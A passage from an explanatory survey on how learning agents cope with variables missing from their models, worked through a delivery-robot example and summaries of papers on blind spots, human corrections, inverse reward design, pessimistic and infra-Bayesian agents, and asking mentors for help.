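But an unstated rule is not the same as a hidden variable. If a door opens whenever the player touches a blue square, the rule is unstated, but the door and the square are both visible. A game requires the player to infer a hidden variable when the same move on two identical screens can have different results. An overall score does not show how well a model handles such cases, including the robot's corridor.

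## How can people's corrections show an agent what it is missing?

A driver who can see the polish can act as the robot's missing sensor, as when the robot asked for the driver's intended speed before each run. This works even if the floor's condition changes at random on every run, which makes the slips indistinguishable from noise to the robot. The driver can also walk beside the robot and object whenever it is about to drive fast on a polished floor. Unlike a sensor, a person can explain the objection or name its cause.

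### What one objection proves

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car keeps driving when an ambulance approaches because its model does not represent ambulances. The road looks the same to it with or without one, and more practice in the simulator would not change that.

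They call such a situation a blind spot. Let s be a state as the agent sees it and π(s) the action it chooses there. Then s is a blind spot if

there is a real state that looks like s to the agent and in which π(s) is unacceptable.

By this definition the corridor is a blind spot for a robot that always drives fast, even though driving fast is fine on half the runs.

A single objection proves that a state is a blind spot if the person is right, but no number of approvals can prove that the state is safe, because the next real situation that looks the same to the agent may be dangerous. With the original persistence of 0.9, a driver who watched ten runs in a row would have nothing to object to 19% of the time (0.5 × 0.9⁹).

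Demonstrations are harder to interpret than objections. If the driver takes over and goes slowly, the robot learns only that the driver acted differently. The driver may have gone slowly because the floor is polished, or because there was no hurry.

### Learning where to ask

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn this evidence into a map of where the agent should ask for help:

1. **Collect labels.** A person corrects the agent as it acts, or demonstrates the task. Each state the agent recognises gets a list of labels, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
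2. **Combine the labels.** An algorithm from 1979, Dawid–Skene, alternates between estimating which states are blind spots and estimating how reliable the labels are. If the person judged the agent's own actions, the algorithm can assume that safe states never receive an objection.
3. **Generalise.** A random forest learns to predict blind spots from the features the agent can see. Because blind spots may be rare, the training data include extra copies of them. The method then sets the threshold for an alarm so that the forest flags about as many states as the training data would suggest.
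4. **Ask selectively.** The agent acts by itself until it reaches a state that the forest flags, and then asks the person what to do.

For example, suppose a tenth of the corridors in a large building are blind spots, and a driver objects to half the fast runs in those corridors, independently from run to run. After three approvals in one corridor, the probability that it is a blind spot falls from 10% to

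0.1 × 0.5³ / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9) = 1.4%.

The estimated probability that a corridor is unsafe never reaches zero, and one objection would raise it to 100%. A majority vote would instead call the corridor safe after two approvals and one objection.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two games. In Catcher, the agent learns to catch falling fruit, but in the altered game some fruit is bad and the agent should move away from it. In FlappyBird, the agent learns to fly high between pipes, but in the altered game it should fly low near copper pipes. The agent can't see whether a fruit is bad or a pipe is copper. A program that had learned the altered game stood in for the person giving corrections. It was either strict, accepting only the best action, or lenient, objecting only to more serious mistakes.

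The table shows the average reward in the altered FlappyBird and how often the agent asked for help.

| Agent | Reward, strict | Asked | Reward, lenient | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations, treating every difference as a possible mistake | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
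| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With lenient corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. It still made many serious mistakes. The threshold treats a mistake and an unnecessary question as equally bad, so a designer who worried more about crashes could lower it.

Expert demonstrations judged by a lenient reviewer gave the worst result, even though they look like careful teaching. An expert flies low well before a copper pipe, where flying high is not yet dangerous. The lenient reviewer therefore approved the agent's choice to fly high there, and the demonstrations never showed what happened closer to the pipe. The agent asked for help in only 5% of cases and did worse than if it had never asked. Corrections avoid this problem because the agent chooses its own path and the person reacts to the mistakes it makes.

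### When nothing visible predicts the blind spot

The third step assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. A car with no concept of an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle in an unusual colour. In Catcher, bad fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen, so the agent could learn to ask for help there. The test therefore shows how well the method works when the assumption holds, but gives little evidence of how often it holds.

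If the caretaker polishes only the corridors near the entrance, the robot could learn from a few objections to ask in every corridor there. But if the caretaker chose corridors at random, the robot could learn nothing about the others from objections in one.

Even with a perfect map, the robot would have to ask on every run, because every run in the corridor looks the same to it. It could add the outcome of its last run to its state, since polish is more likely after a slip than after a clean run. But the two resulting states would still be blind spots, because one bad case is enough to meet the definition. For deciding when to ask, the probability that the action is unacceptable now would be more useful than the probability that it is ever unacceptable.

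### When no known goal explains a correction

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no variable for its distance from people, but it does have one for its distance from the table. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the arm to stay low. The missing variable affects what matters to the person, so the robot could make this mistake even if it predicted its own movements perfectly.

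The robot represents a goal as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as distance from the table or the angle of a cup. Learning from corrections normally means adjusting the weights until the person's behaviour makes sense. Bobu and colleagues have the robot first ask whether any weights would make sense of it. They assume that people tend to choose pushes that achieve what they want with little effort. A number β measures how closely a push fits this assumption, and the robot estimates it as

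β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the actual push and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The double bars give the size of a push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. If the person could have made the same change with much less effort, β is low, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

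Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, a push can go down or sideways, and λ is 1. A push of 4 units down and 0.5 sideways has a squared size of 16.25. A push straight down would have lowered the arm equally far with a squared size of 16, so β = 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. A push of 1 unit down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 17, but a push straight down would have needed only 1, so β = 2 / (2 × 16) = 0.06. The second push also lowered the arm, but the person probably made it for another reason.

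The robot then changes its weights θ by

θ_new = θ_old − αw(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned),

where Φ stands for the features of the whole movement and α sets the speed of learning. The factor w is the probability that the correction concerns a feature the robot knows. Ordinary methods set it to 1. If such a method would change a weight by 0.5 and w is 0.1, the weight changes by only 0.05.

To relate β to w, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature to correct and recorded their pushes. They then tested the method with 12 people who corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. The new method ended up significantly closer to the correct behaviour than ordinary learning when the robot lacked the feature being corrected, and did about equally well when the robot already had it. People also noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate it significantly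 better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

That last result is not surprising, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction. In one task, the robot held the cup at the wrong angle and had no feature for the angle. Ignoring the person's push kept the robot from changing the cup's height by mistake, but it could not learn to hold the cup upright.

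### When the wrong feature fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot considered 19 possible goals, each a different set of weights on three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop), and compared them at nine levels of β from 0.01 to 100. When 12 people showed it how to keep a cup away from the laptop, it inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from a person, so when they instead kept the cup away from their bodies, its confidence was low for every goal.

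The result changed when people started from another position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. Other paths did not avoid the laptop, and adding them to the data lowered the robot's confidence.

The same could happen in the corridor. Suppose the robot can detect squeaking wheels but not polish, and the driver slows it down on every polished run. The wheels squeak on 80% of polished runs and 20% of dry ones, so the robot could conclude that the driver dislikes noise. This explanation fits four runs out of five, and the robot can attribute the fifth to human error. It could find its mistake by looking at the quiet runs on which the driver still slowed it down, but it would need many varied corrections to do this.

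Bobu and colleagues consider this the method's biggest limitation. The more goals a robot can represent, the more likely one of them will fit any single correction. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about people. If someone is clumsy with the arm, β will be low even when the robot has every feature it needs.

### Asking which variable is missing

An agent that realises it doesn't understand something could ask a person. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley. After several good harvests, many of the crops come out deformed. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of the fungus or the fungicide, and it would probably never have learned about them by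 planting more barley.

The 2019 method of Innes and Lascarides extends this to tasks with many steps. An expert can help the agent in three ways:

- **Suggesting a better action.** If the agent has been doing badly for a while, the expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step. The suggestion may be an action that the agent did not know existed.
- **Resolving contradictory advice.** The agent at first assumes that the advice applies to every state that looks the same. If the expert later gives the opposite advice in such a state, the agent asks which variable differed between the two occasions. The expert names one.
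- **Explaining an unexpected reward.** If the agent can't fit the rewards it has received, it asks which variable that it doesn't yet associate with rewards affects them. Again the expert names one.

The third case relies on a logical contradiction. Innes and Lascarides assume that the reward depends only on the state and involves no chance. Let v(s) be the part of state s that the agent can represent. If

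v(s₁) = v(s₂) but R(s₁) ≠ R(s₂),

then no function of the agent's own variables can give both rewards, so a variable must be missing. For example, suppose the robot delivers two pans of soup in what it sees as identical conditions, and earns 10 points for one and 2 for the other because the soup had gone cold. Two deliveries are enough to prove that something is missing, whereas the tests based on slips needed dozens of runs. But the proof fails if rewards vary by chance. If a customer sometimes gives 10 points and sometimes 2 for equally hot soup, the robot would ask about a variable that does not exist.

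Contradictory advice can also show the robot that it is missing a variable. In the corridor, the driver might say after one run that driving slowly would have been better, and after another that driving fast would have been. The robot asks what differed, and the driver answers "floor polish". The robot then stops assuming that either piece of advice applies to every run. It keeps the weaker conclusion that slow driving is better in at least one situation that looks like this, which remains true whatever it learns later.

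### What the guarantee requires

Innes and Lascarides proved that, however little the agent knows at the start, its average loss compared with the best possible behaviour eventually falls to a level the expert tolerates. While the loss is above that level, the expert keeps giving advice, which must at some point mention an unknown action or contradict earlier advice. Each contradiction reveals another variable. Since there are finitely many actions and variables, the loss can't stay above that level forever. The proof assumes that, for every variable, changing it alone would sometimes change the best action.

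In the first of two standard problems used to test the method, a robot fetches coffee and should take an umbrella if it rains. The problem has six variables and four actions, but the agent initially knew only one variable, whether the user has coffee, and one action, moving. It learned the best behaviour within 1,000 steps. With a more tolerant expert, it typically never learned about the umbrella, because the penalty for getting wet was too small for the expert to step in. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's performance but doesn't ensure that it discovers every variable and action.

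The second problem was a factory with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent started with one variable and four actions, and believed its only goal was to connect two parts. It again converged on the best behaviour, and learned faster when it kept what it had learned before each discovery.

All of this depends on an ideal expert who knows the true problem completely, never makes a mistake, always cooperates and shares a formal language with the agent. In both problems, a program with full knowledge of the task filled this role. A human driver would be less reliable. Suppose the corridor is always dry, so no variable is missing, but each piece of the driver's advice has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake in 500 pieces of advice is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%. A mistake would contradict the other advice, and the robot would treat the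 contradiction as proof of a missing variable. An agent that learns from real people would have to weigh contradictions as evidence rather than proof, much as Ramakrishnan and colleagues weigh noisy labels.

The method also assumes that an agent can observe a variable as soon as it knows the variable exists. That may be true of an umbrella, but the corridor robot's camera would still show the same floor after the driver had said "polish". The variable would then be in the robot's model but still hidden from its camera. The robot would need a new sensor, more help from the driver, or a belief about the floor that it updates after each run.

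### Corrections in ordinary language

Language models let people correct an agent in ordinary words instead of a formal language. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses these corrections to edit a robot's list of features. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features explain the correction. If they don't, the model names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it. It can then widen the feature to cover all electronics and switch off features that no longer matter. The robot still learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

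In simple navigation tasks, scored from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX and ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, both scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list in one step scored 0.64. Adding the missing feature was therefore fairly easy with the right procedure. When the robot also had to widen one feature and remove another, FLEX scored 0.99, the one-step rewrite 0.78 and ALGAE 0.69. Over a series of five corrections to a simulated arm, the methods other than FLEX got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

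Twelve people also typed corrections in their own words, and rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than ALGAE or a method that can only remove features. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it handles widely shared preferences better than personal or surprising ones. It can also add only features that its code can compute from the robot's data. If the driver said "Slow down, they've just polished the floor", FLEX could name the right variable, but its code couldn't compute it without a measurement of the polish.

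People can show an agent a feature that is hard to describe. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), an earlier method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning lets a person teach a new feature by guiding the robot from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each path. In the *Environment Edits* method, people move objects instead of guiding the robot. Because the robot's movement stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the correction, which avoids the confusion between the laptop and the person's body.

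Other robots ask for guidance on their own initiative. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrates a task, always keeping a cup upright but moving it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the distance to the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations.

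In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations improved the robot's learned goal by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named a feature to focus on. Demonstrations made the learned goal slightly worse when the robot asked for them without explanation (−0.018) or first showed what it would do (−0.016). The improvement depended on giving the named feature extra weight during learning, which made sense only because the robot had told people to focus on it. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well it would choose one.

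These questions only cover features already on the robot's list, because the robot can't measure how much a feature varies until it is listed. The robot would therefore never ask about polish this way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which targets unclear features by asking people to compare options, also assumes that someone has supplied the list.

Language models cannot yet replace the person in every kind of correction. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) used single sentences to correct robots whose training had ended. After a change in the workspace, one robot missed both objects it had to grasp until a person corrected it with a sentence. A model that could see the scene did not do as well as the person, who seemed better at judging when and by how much the robot had missed. But the robots did not learn from these corrections, so each new task or change in the workspace needed another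 sentence.

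## How should an agent act before it knows what is missing?

An agent that suspects a gap in its model usually has to keep acting while it looks for the missing variable, which it may never find. It can trust the model anyway, choose actions that would be acceptable even if the model were badly wrong, or ask someone who knows more.

To compare these options in the corridor, suppose a fast run earns 1 point if it is clean and loses 1 point if the robot slips. A slow run always earns 0.1 points and gives the robot no information about the floor. A robot with no concept of polish expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from a fast run, so it always drives fast. A robot that plans for the worst floor expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so it always drives slowly and earns 0.1. A robot that could see the polish would drive fast on dry floors, for 0.8 points on average, and slowly on polished ones, for 0.1,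 which would give it an overall average of 0.45.

Constant caution therefore costs 0.1 points per run compared with ignoring the problem, and 0.35 compared with solving it. The comparison changes with the cost of a slip:

| Points lost in a slip | Always fast | Always slow | Polish visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | −3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

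A robot that plans for the worst floor drives slowly whenever the penalty for a slip is more than 0.29 points, although driving fast earns more on average until the penalty reaches 1.25 points. If the penalty is above 8 points, the robot should drive slowly even on a dry floor, so seeing the polish would not help it.

The table leaves out what the robot learns. A robot that always drives slowly would know no more about the floor after 10,000 runs than at the start, because the tests that could reveal the polish need fast runs. Suppose the robot loses 2 points per slip. It would then score about 30 points less over 100 fast runs than over 100 slow ones, but the fast runs would usually be enough to show that slips come in spells. If someone fitted a polish sensor as a result, the robot would regain the 30 points within another 100 runs.

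### When the designer forgot about lava

Sometimes the agent's goal omits something that matters because the designer did not think of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

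Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. The reward for a path ξ is again a weighted sum of features, w · φ(ξ), with weights w and features φ(ξ) such as the number of grass squares. They assume that Alice tends to write weights w′ that produce good behaviour in the training environment M, as judged by the weights w that she really has in mind:

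P(w′ | w, M) ∝ exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)]).

The expectation is over the paths that a robot following w′ would take in M, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. Because M contains no lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, so the reward Alice wrote gives no evidence about which weight is right.

The robot draws a sample W of possible weights and chooses the path with the best worst case:

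ξ\* = argmax over ξ of the minimum over w in W of w · φ(ξ).

For example, suppose the reward weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and a shortcut over one square of lava saves time worth 2 points. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut loses a net 8 points, so a cautious robot that plans for the worst case goes round.

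Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a feature for lava that had never been active. In the harder ones, it had no such feature, and each square instead produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice's reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious robot still avoided the lava, because its readings there were unlike those from familiar terrain and the possible reward functions assigned them different values.

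The method did worse when the readings first went through a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the planner then had no way to tell them apart. The corridor is a more extreme case because polished and dry floors give the robot identical readings. Every possible w therefore assigns both floors the same reward, and the robot has driven there many times, so it has no reason to be cautious.

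Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of worst-case planning, which is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. Its agent collects new environments in batches, asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each, and plans cautiously until the answers settle how much weight each feature has in the reward. The agent adapted quickly to new features in a simulated grid world. But because the reward is still a weighted sum of features, the agent can only learn about a factor that those features capture.

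### Pessimism about the world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same caution to the agent's model of the world. Their agent assigns a probability to each of a possibly infinite list of world models and updates it with Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of the total probability, such as 95%.
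2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of a human mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor would beat the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it follows its own policy.

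Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the robot spilling soup for the first time. For any such event E, one possible model matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Since E has never happened, the agent's observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or defers.

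The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the model in which E ends all reward. If that is 0.001, then β must be 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1%. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance.

All of this requires the true world to be among the agent's models. This is a weak assumption if the agent's models include every computable world. Some of those models contain a two-valued condition that comes and goes exactly as the polish does, so nothing is missing from the agent's hypotheses, even if it has no name for polish. But no real computer could run such an agent. A practical robot would have a much shorter list of models, and pessimism offers little protection when the true world isn't on the list. A robot whose list contains only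 constant slip rates becomes almost certain that the rate is close to 0.4. Even at a rate of 0.41, a fast run earns 0.18 points, so the pessimistic robot still drives fast.

The theorem also covers only events that the agent's own record of actions, observations and rewards determines. That includes spilling soup if the robot can detect the spill, but not driving fast on polish, because the robot's record can be the same whether or not the floor is polished. Another slip would not be unprecedented, since the robot has slipped before.

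### Planning without a true model

AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, interviewed Vanessa Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism, a framework that she and Alex Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) The agent chooses the policy π with the best worst-case expected reward over the set C:

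π\* = argmax over π of the minimum over p in C of E[reward | p, π].

In the corridor, the hypothesis could be that the slip probability on each fast run is between 0.1 and 0.7, with no assumption about what determines it. This hypothesis is true, although it leaves out the polish and how long it lasts. The truth only has to lie inside one of the agent's sets, which is a weaker requirement than Cohen and Hutter's. The post *crisp supra decision processes* applies this to agents that merge several detailed states into one. If the merged state has a set of transition probabilities instead of a single one, the agent can ignore the details and still have a performance guarantee in the full problem.

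Of the four approaches, this one most closely matches the case of a missing variable, but someone still has to supply a wide enough range. If the designers took the range from the robot's average slip rate, they might choose 0.38 to 0.42. The robot would then expect at least 0.16 points from each fast run, but would lose 0.4 points per run while the floor was polished.

With the right range, the robot drives slowly and is guaranteed 0.1 points per run. Kosoy (2024, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*) studies agents that have to learn the sets from experience and proves limits on their regret for certain classes of problem. She measures regret against the best worst-case value. By this measure, a robot that always drives slowly has no regret, although it earns 0.35 points less per run than one that can see the polish.

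One argument for the rule, noted in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), is that maximising worst-case expected utility over a convex set follows from natural axioms about preferences. Whether those axioms suit the robot depends on what it faces. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two options, the first paying out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, possibly because an opponent chose them. The agent always took the second option, and would have done so however often the first one paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an opponent could make the first option look good and then lower its payout. A caretaker applying polish isn't trying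 to trick the robot, so the robot has less reason to ignore the pattern in its slips.

Infra-Bayesianism also changes how an agent updates. Each hypothesis contains evaluators of the form

a(f) = λ E[f] + b,

where f is the reward over a whole history, λ is a scale and b is an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, ordinary updating discards them. The infra-Bayesian agent adds the reward it would have expected from them to b, so that the plan it judged best in advance remains the best afterwards.

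In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that could learn. One of two options paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The worst-case agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option was better, but none to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with agents that maximised expected reward. Regret is relative to the best policy for the actual world.

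| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Expected reward, assuming 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Expected reward, assuming 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Expected reward, assuming 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did better only when the other agent badly underestimated the risk. When most worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's median regret was about 100 times the other agent's. Both agents knew from the start that one option might be a trap, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong probabilities rather than of a missing variable.

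### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent that learns only by trial can't always avoid permanent harm. Suppose it must choose between two unknown doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without opening one. A mentor who knows the doors can tell the agent which to open, but the agent has to know when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, any agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments.

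Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, found conditions under which an agent can earn nearly as much as its mentor and gradually stop asking. The main one is local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one state is also nearly right in similar states. If s and s′ are two states and m(s) is the mentor's action in s, then in terms of reward r the condition is

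|r(s, m(s)) − r(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. A similar condition applies to the probabilities of the next state. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Use the mentor's past answers to propose an action.
2. Find the nearest earlier state in which the agent asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action.
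3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action. Occasionally ask anyway, at random, to improve later proposals.

The agent still makes mistakes in familiar territory, but each one adds at most about Lε to the chance of disaster. Plaut and colleagues choose ε and the rate of random questions so that the total added risk shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and let a = (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Up to constant factors, their bounds are

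regret ≤ L Tᵃ (d log T + 1/σ) and questions ≤ Tᵃ (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]).

Here d measures the complexity of the mentor's possible policies, σ is higher when states are more spread out and so less able to target the agent's weaknesses, and D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. (A version of the bounds without 1/σ holds for arbitrary states, if the class of policies is simpler.)

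Since a is less than 1, average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both fall to zero, but they can fall very slowly. Over a million steps, Tᵃ is about 32,000 with one dimension and 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of this slow decline and partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance between states.

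The corridor violates the main condition. To the robot, a polished run and a dry run are the same state, so the distance between them is zero. But copying the driver's choice from a dry run to a polished one means driving fast for −0.4 points instead of slowly for 0.1. The loss is 0.5, which is greater than L × 0 for any value of L. The robot would find an earlier run at distance zero on which the driver went fast, treat the corridor as familiar, and stop asking except at random. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant.

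The robot could add its recent slips to its description of the state, which would put some distance between runs that follow a slip and runs that follow a clean run. This would only partly separate the two floors, and each added dimension increases the number of questions.

A mentor who sees more than the agent also undermines the promise, here and in Cohen and Hutter's work, that the agent will match the mentor's performance. The driver can score 0.45 points per run by looking at the floor. No policy based on the robot's own record can score that much, so the robot would have to keep asking the driver.

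### What is an unknown possibility worth?

An agent that reaches a state it has never conceived of needs an initial value for it. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues use the average value of the states the agent already knows, which they present as a neutral choice when the agent knows nothing about the new state. For example, a robot that knows three rooms worth 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 values a fourth room at 0.4 until it learns more.

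However, their proof treats it as an optimistic one. The learning method explores by keeping an upper limit on the value of every state, and the proof holds only if that limit is high enough. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a "homeland condition", under which unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state. They also assume that any action can lead from any state to any other with at least a small probability, so the agent soon discovers every state. Under these assumptions, its total regret over T attempts grows roughly as √T, as it does for standard methods that are given all the states from the start.

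The agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, so even after a terrible discovery it can lose at most the reward from the rest of that attempt. An average value is therefore reasonable for this agent, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase and never return. Cohen and Hutter's agent allows for such permanent losses by including models in which a new event ends all reward, though it may miss opportunities as a result.

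Philosophers have debated the related question of how to account for theories that nobody has thought of. Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the known theories is true. Wesley Salmon objected in 1990 that nobody can work out how likely the evidence would be under an unspecified theory, and suggested comparing only the theories that exist. Steele and Stefánsson also reject a catch-all as a general model of unawareness.

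For an agent that has to act, there is a further problem. Suppose the robot gives the catch-all a probability of 5%, and let v be the value of a fast run if the catch-all is true. The expected value of driving fast is then

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05v = 0.19 + 0.05v.

If the slow run is still worth 0.1, driving fast is better as long as v is above −1.8. An ordinary slip loses 1 point, so the catch-all doesn't change the decision. If v is −100, because the unknown factor could destroy the robot, driving fast is worth −4.81. The decision depends entirely on v, and the catch-all gives no way to estimate it.

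The catch-all may also affect slow runs. For instance, a slow robot might block a fire exit when people need it. If the unknown factor is equally bad at both speeds, it cancels out and the robot should drive fast. Preferring caution therefore assumes that the cautious action is less exposed to unknown dangers, which is plausible for slow driving but may not always be true. If every action could end in disaster, Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns each one a worst-case value of zero and defers to the mentor.

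### Pausing, testing and paying for information

The simplest response is to stop, perhaps when an alarm goes off. In one version of inverse reward design, the robot values its starting position at zero under every possible reward function, so it stays put when those functions differ widely. Whether stopping is safe depends on the agent's surroundings, since a delivery robot can wait in a corridor but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

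A temporary pause often works better than a permanent one. If the robot drives slowly for two runs after every slip and then tries a fast run again, it earns 0.26 points per run, more than it would by always driving fast (0.2) or always driving slowly (0.1). It can do this without a concept of polish. With a pause of five runs, the average drops to 0.24, because the robot often drives slowly on floors that have become dry again. If the floor's condition changed at random on every run, pausing would not help.

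Another option is to experiment where mistakes are reversible. The robot could make its fast runs with empty pans, so that a slip spills nothing. Plaut and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Grinsztajn and colleagues, for learning which steps an agent can undo. If one state always comes before another in the agent's experience, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. But a missing variable can also make this judgement wrong. A robot that has always recovered from its slips will treat slipping as reversible, even on a landing where a slip would send it down the stairs.

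The robot can also spend points on a sensor that detects the polish before every run. This would raise its earnings from 0.2 to 0.45 points per run, or from 0.26 to 0.45 if it already pauses after slips. If the sensor took 50 points, the robot would earn them back in about 200 runs in the first case and 265 in the second.

If the robot asks the driver instead, it needn't ask every time, because the floor usually stays the same for a while. Suppose it follows the driver's advice on the current run and keeps the same speed until it asks again. Before any deduction for the questions, it earns 0.45 points per run if it asks every time, 0.42 if it asks every second time and 0.37 if it asks every fourth time. If each question deducts 0.1 points, asking every second time is best and leaves 0.37 points per run. The robot can find this interval by trying several intervals, without learning what the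 driver is looking at.

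## What happens to an agent's beliefs and goals when the new variable is added?

Suppose the delivery robot adds floor polish to its model, either because the driver named it or because the robot inferred a hidden condition from its record. Its probabilities and orders both predate this change, so it has to decide how much of each to keep.

The usual rule for learning does not help, because it only moves probability among possibilities that the agent already has.

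### Keeping the old proportions

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that an agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are events it already thought possible, then

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F).

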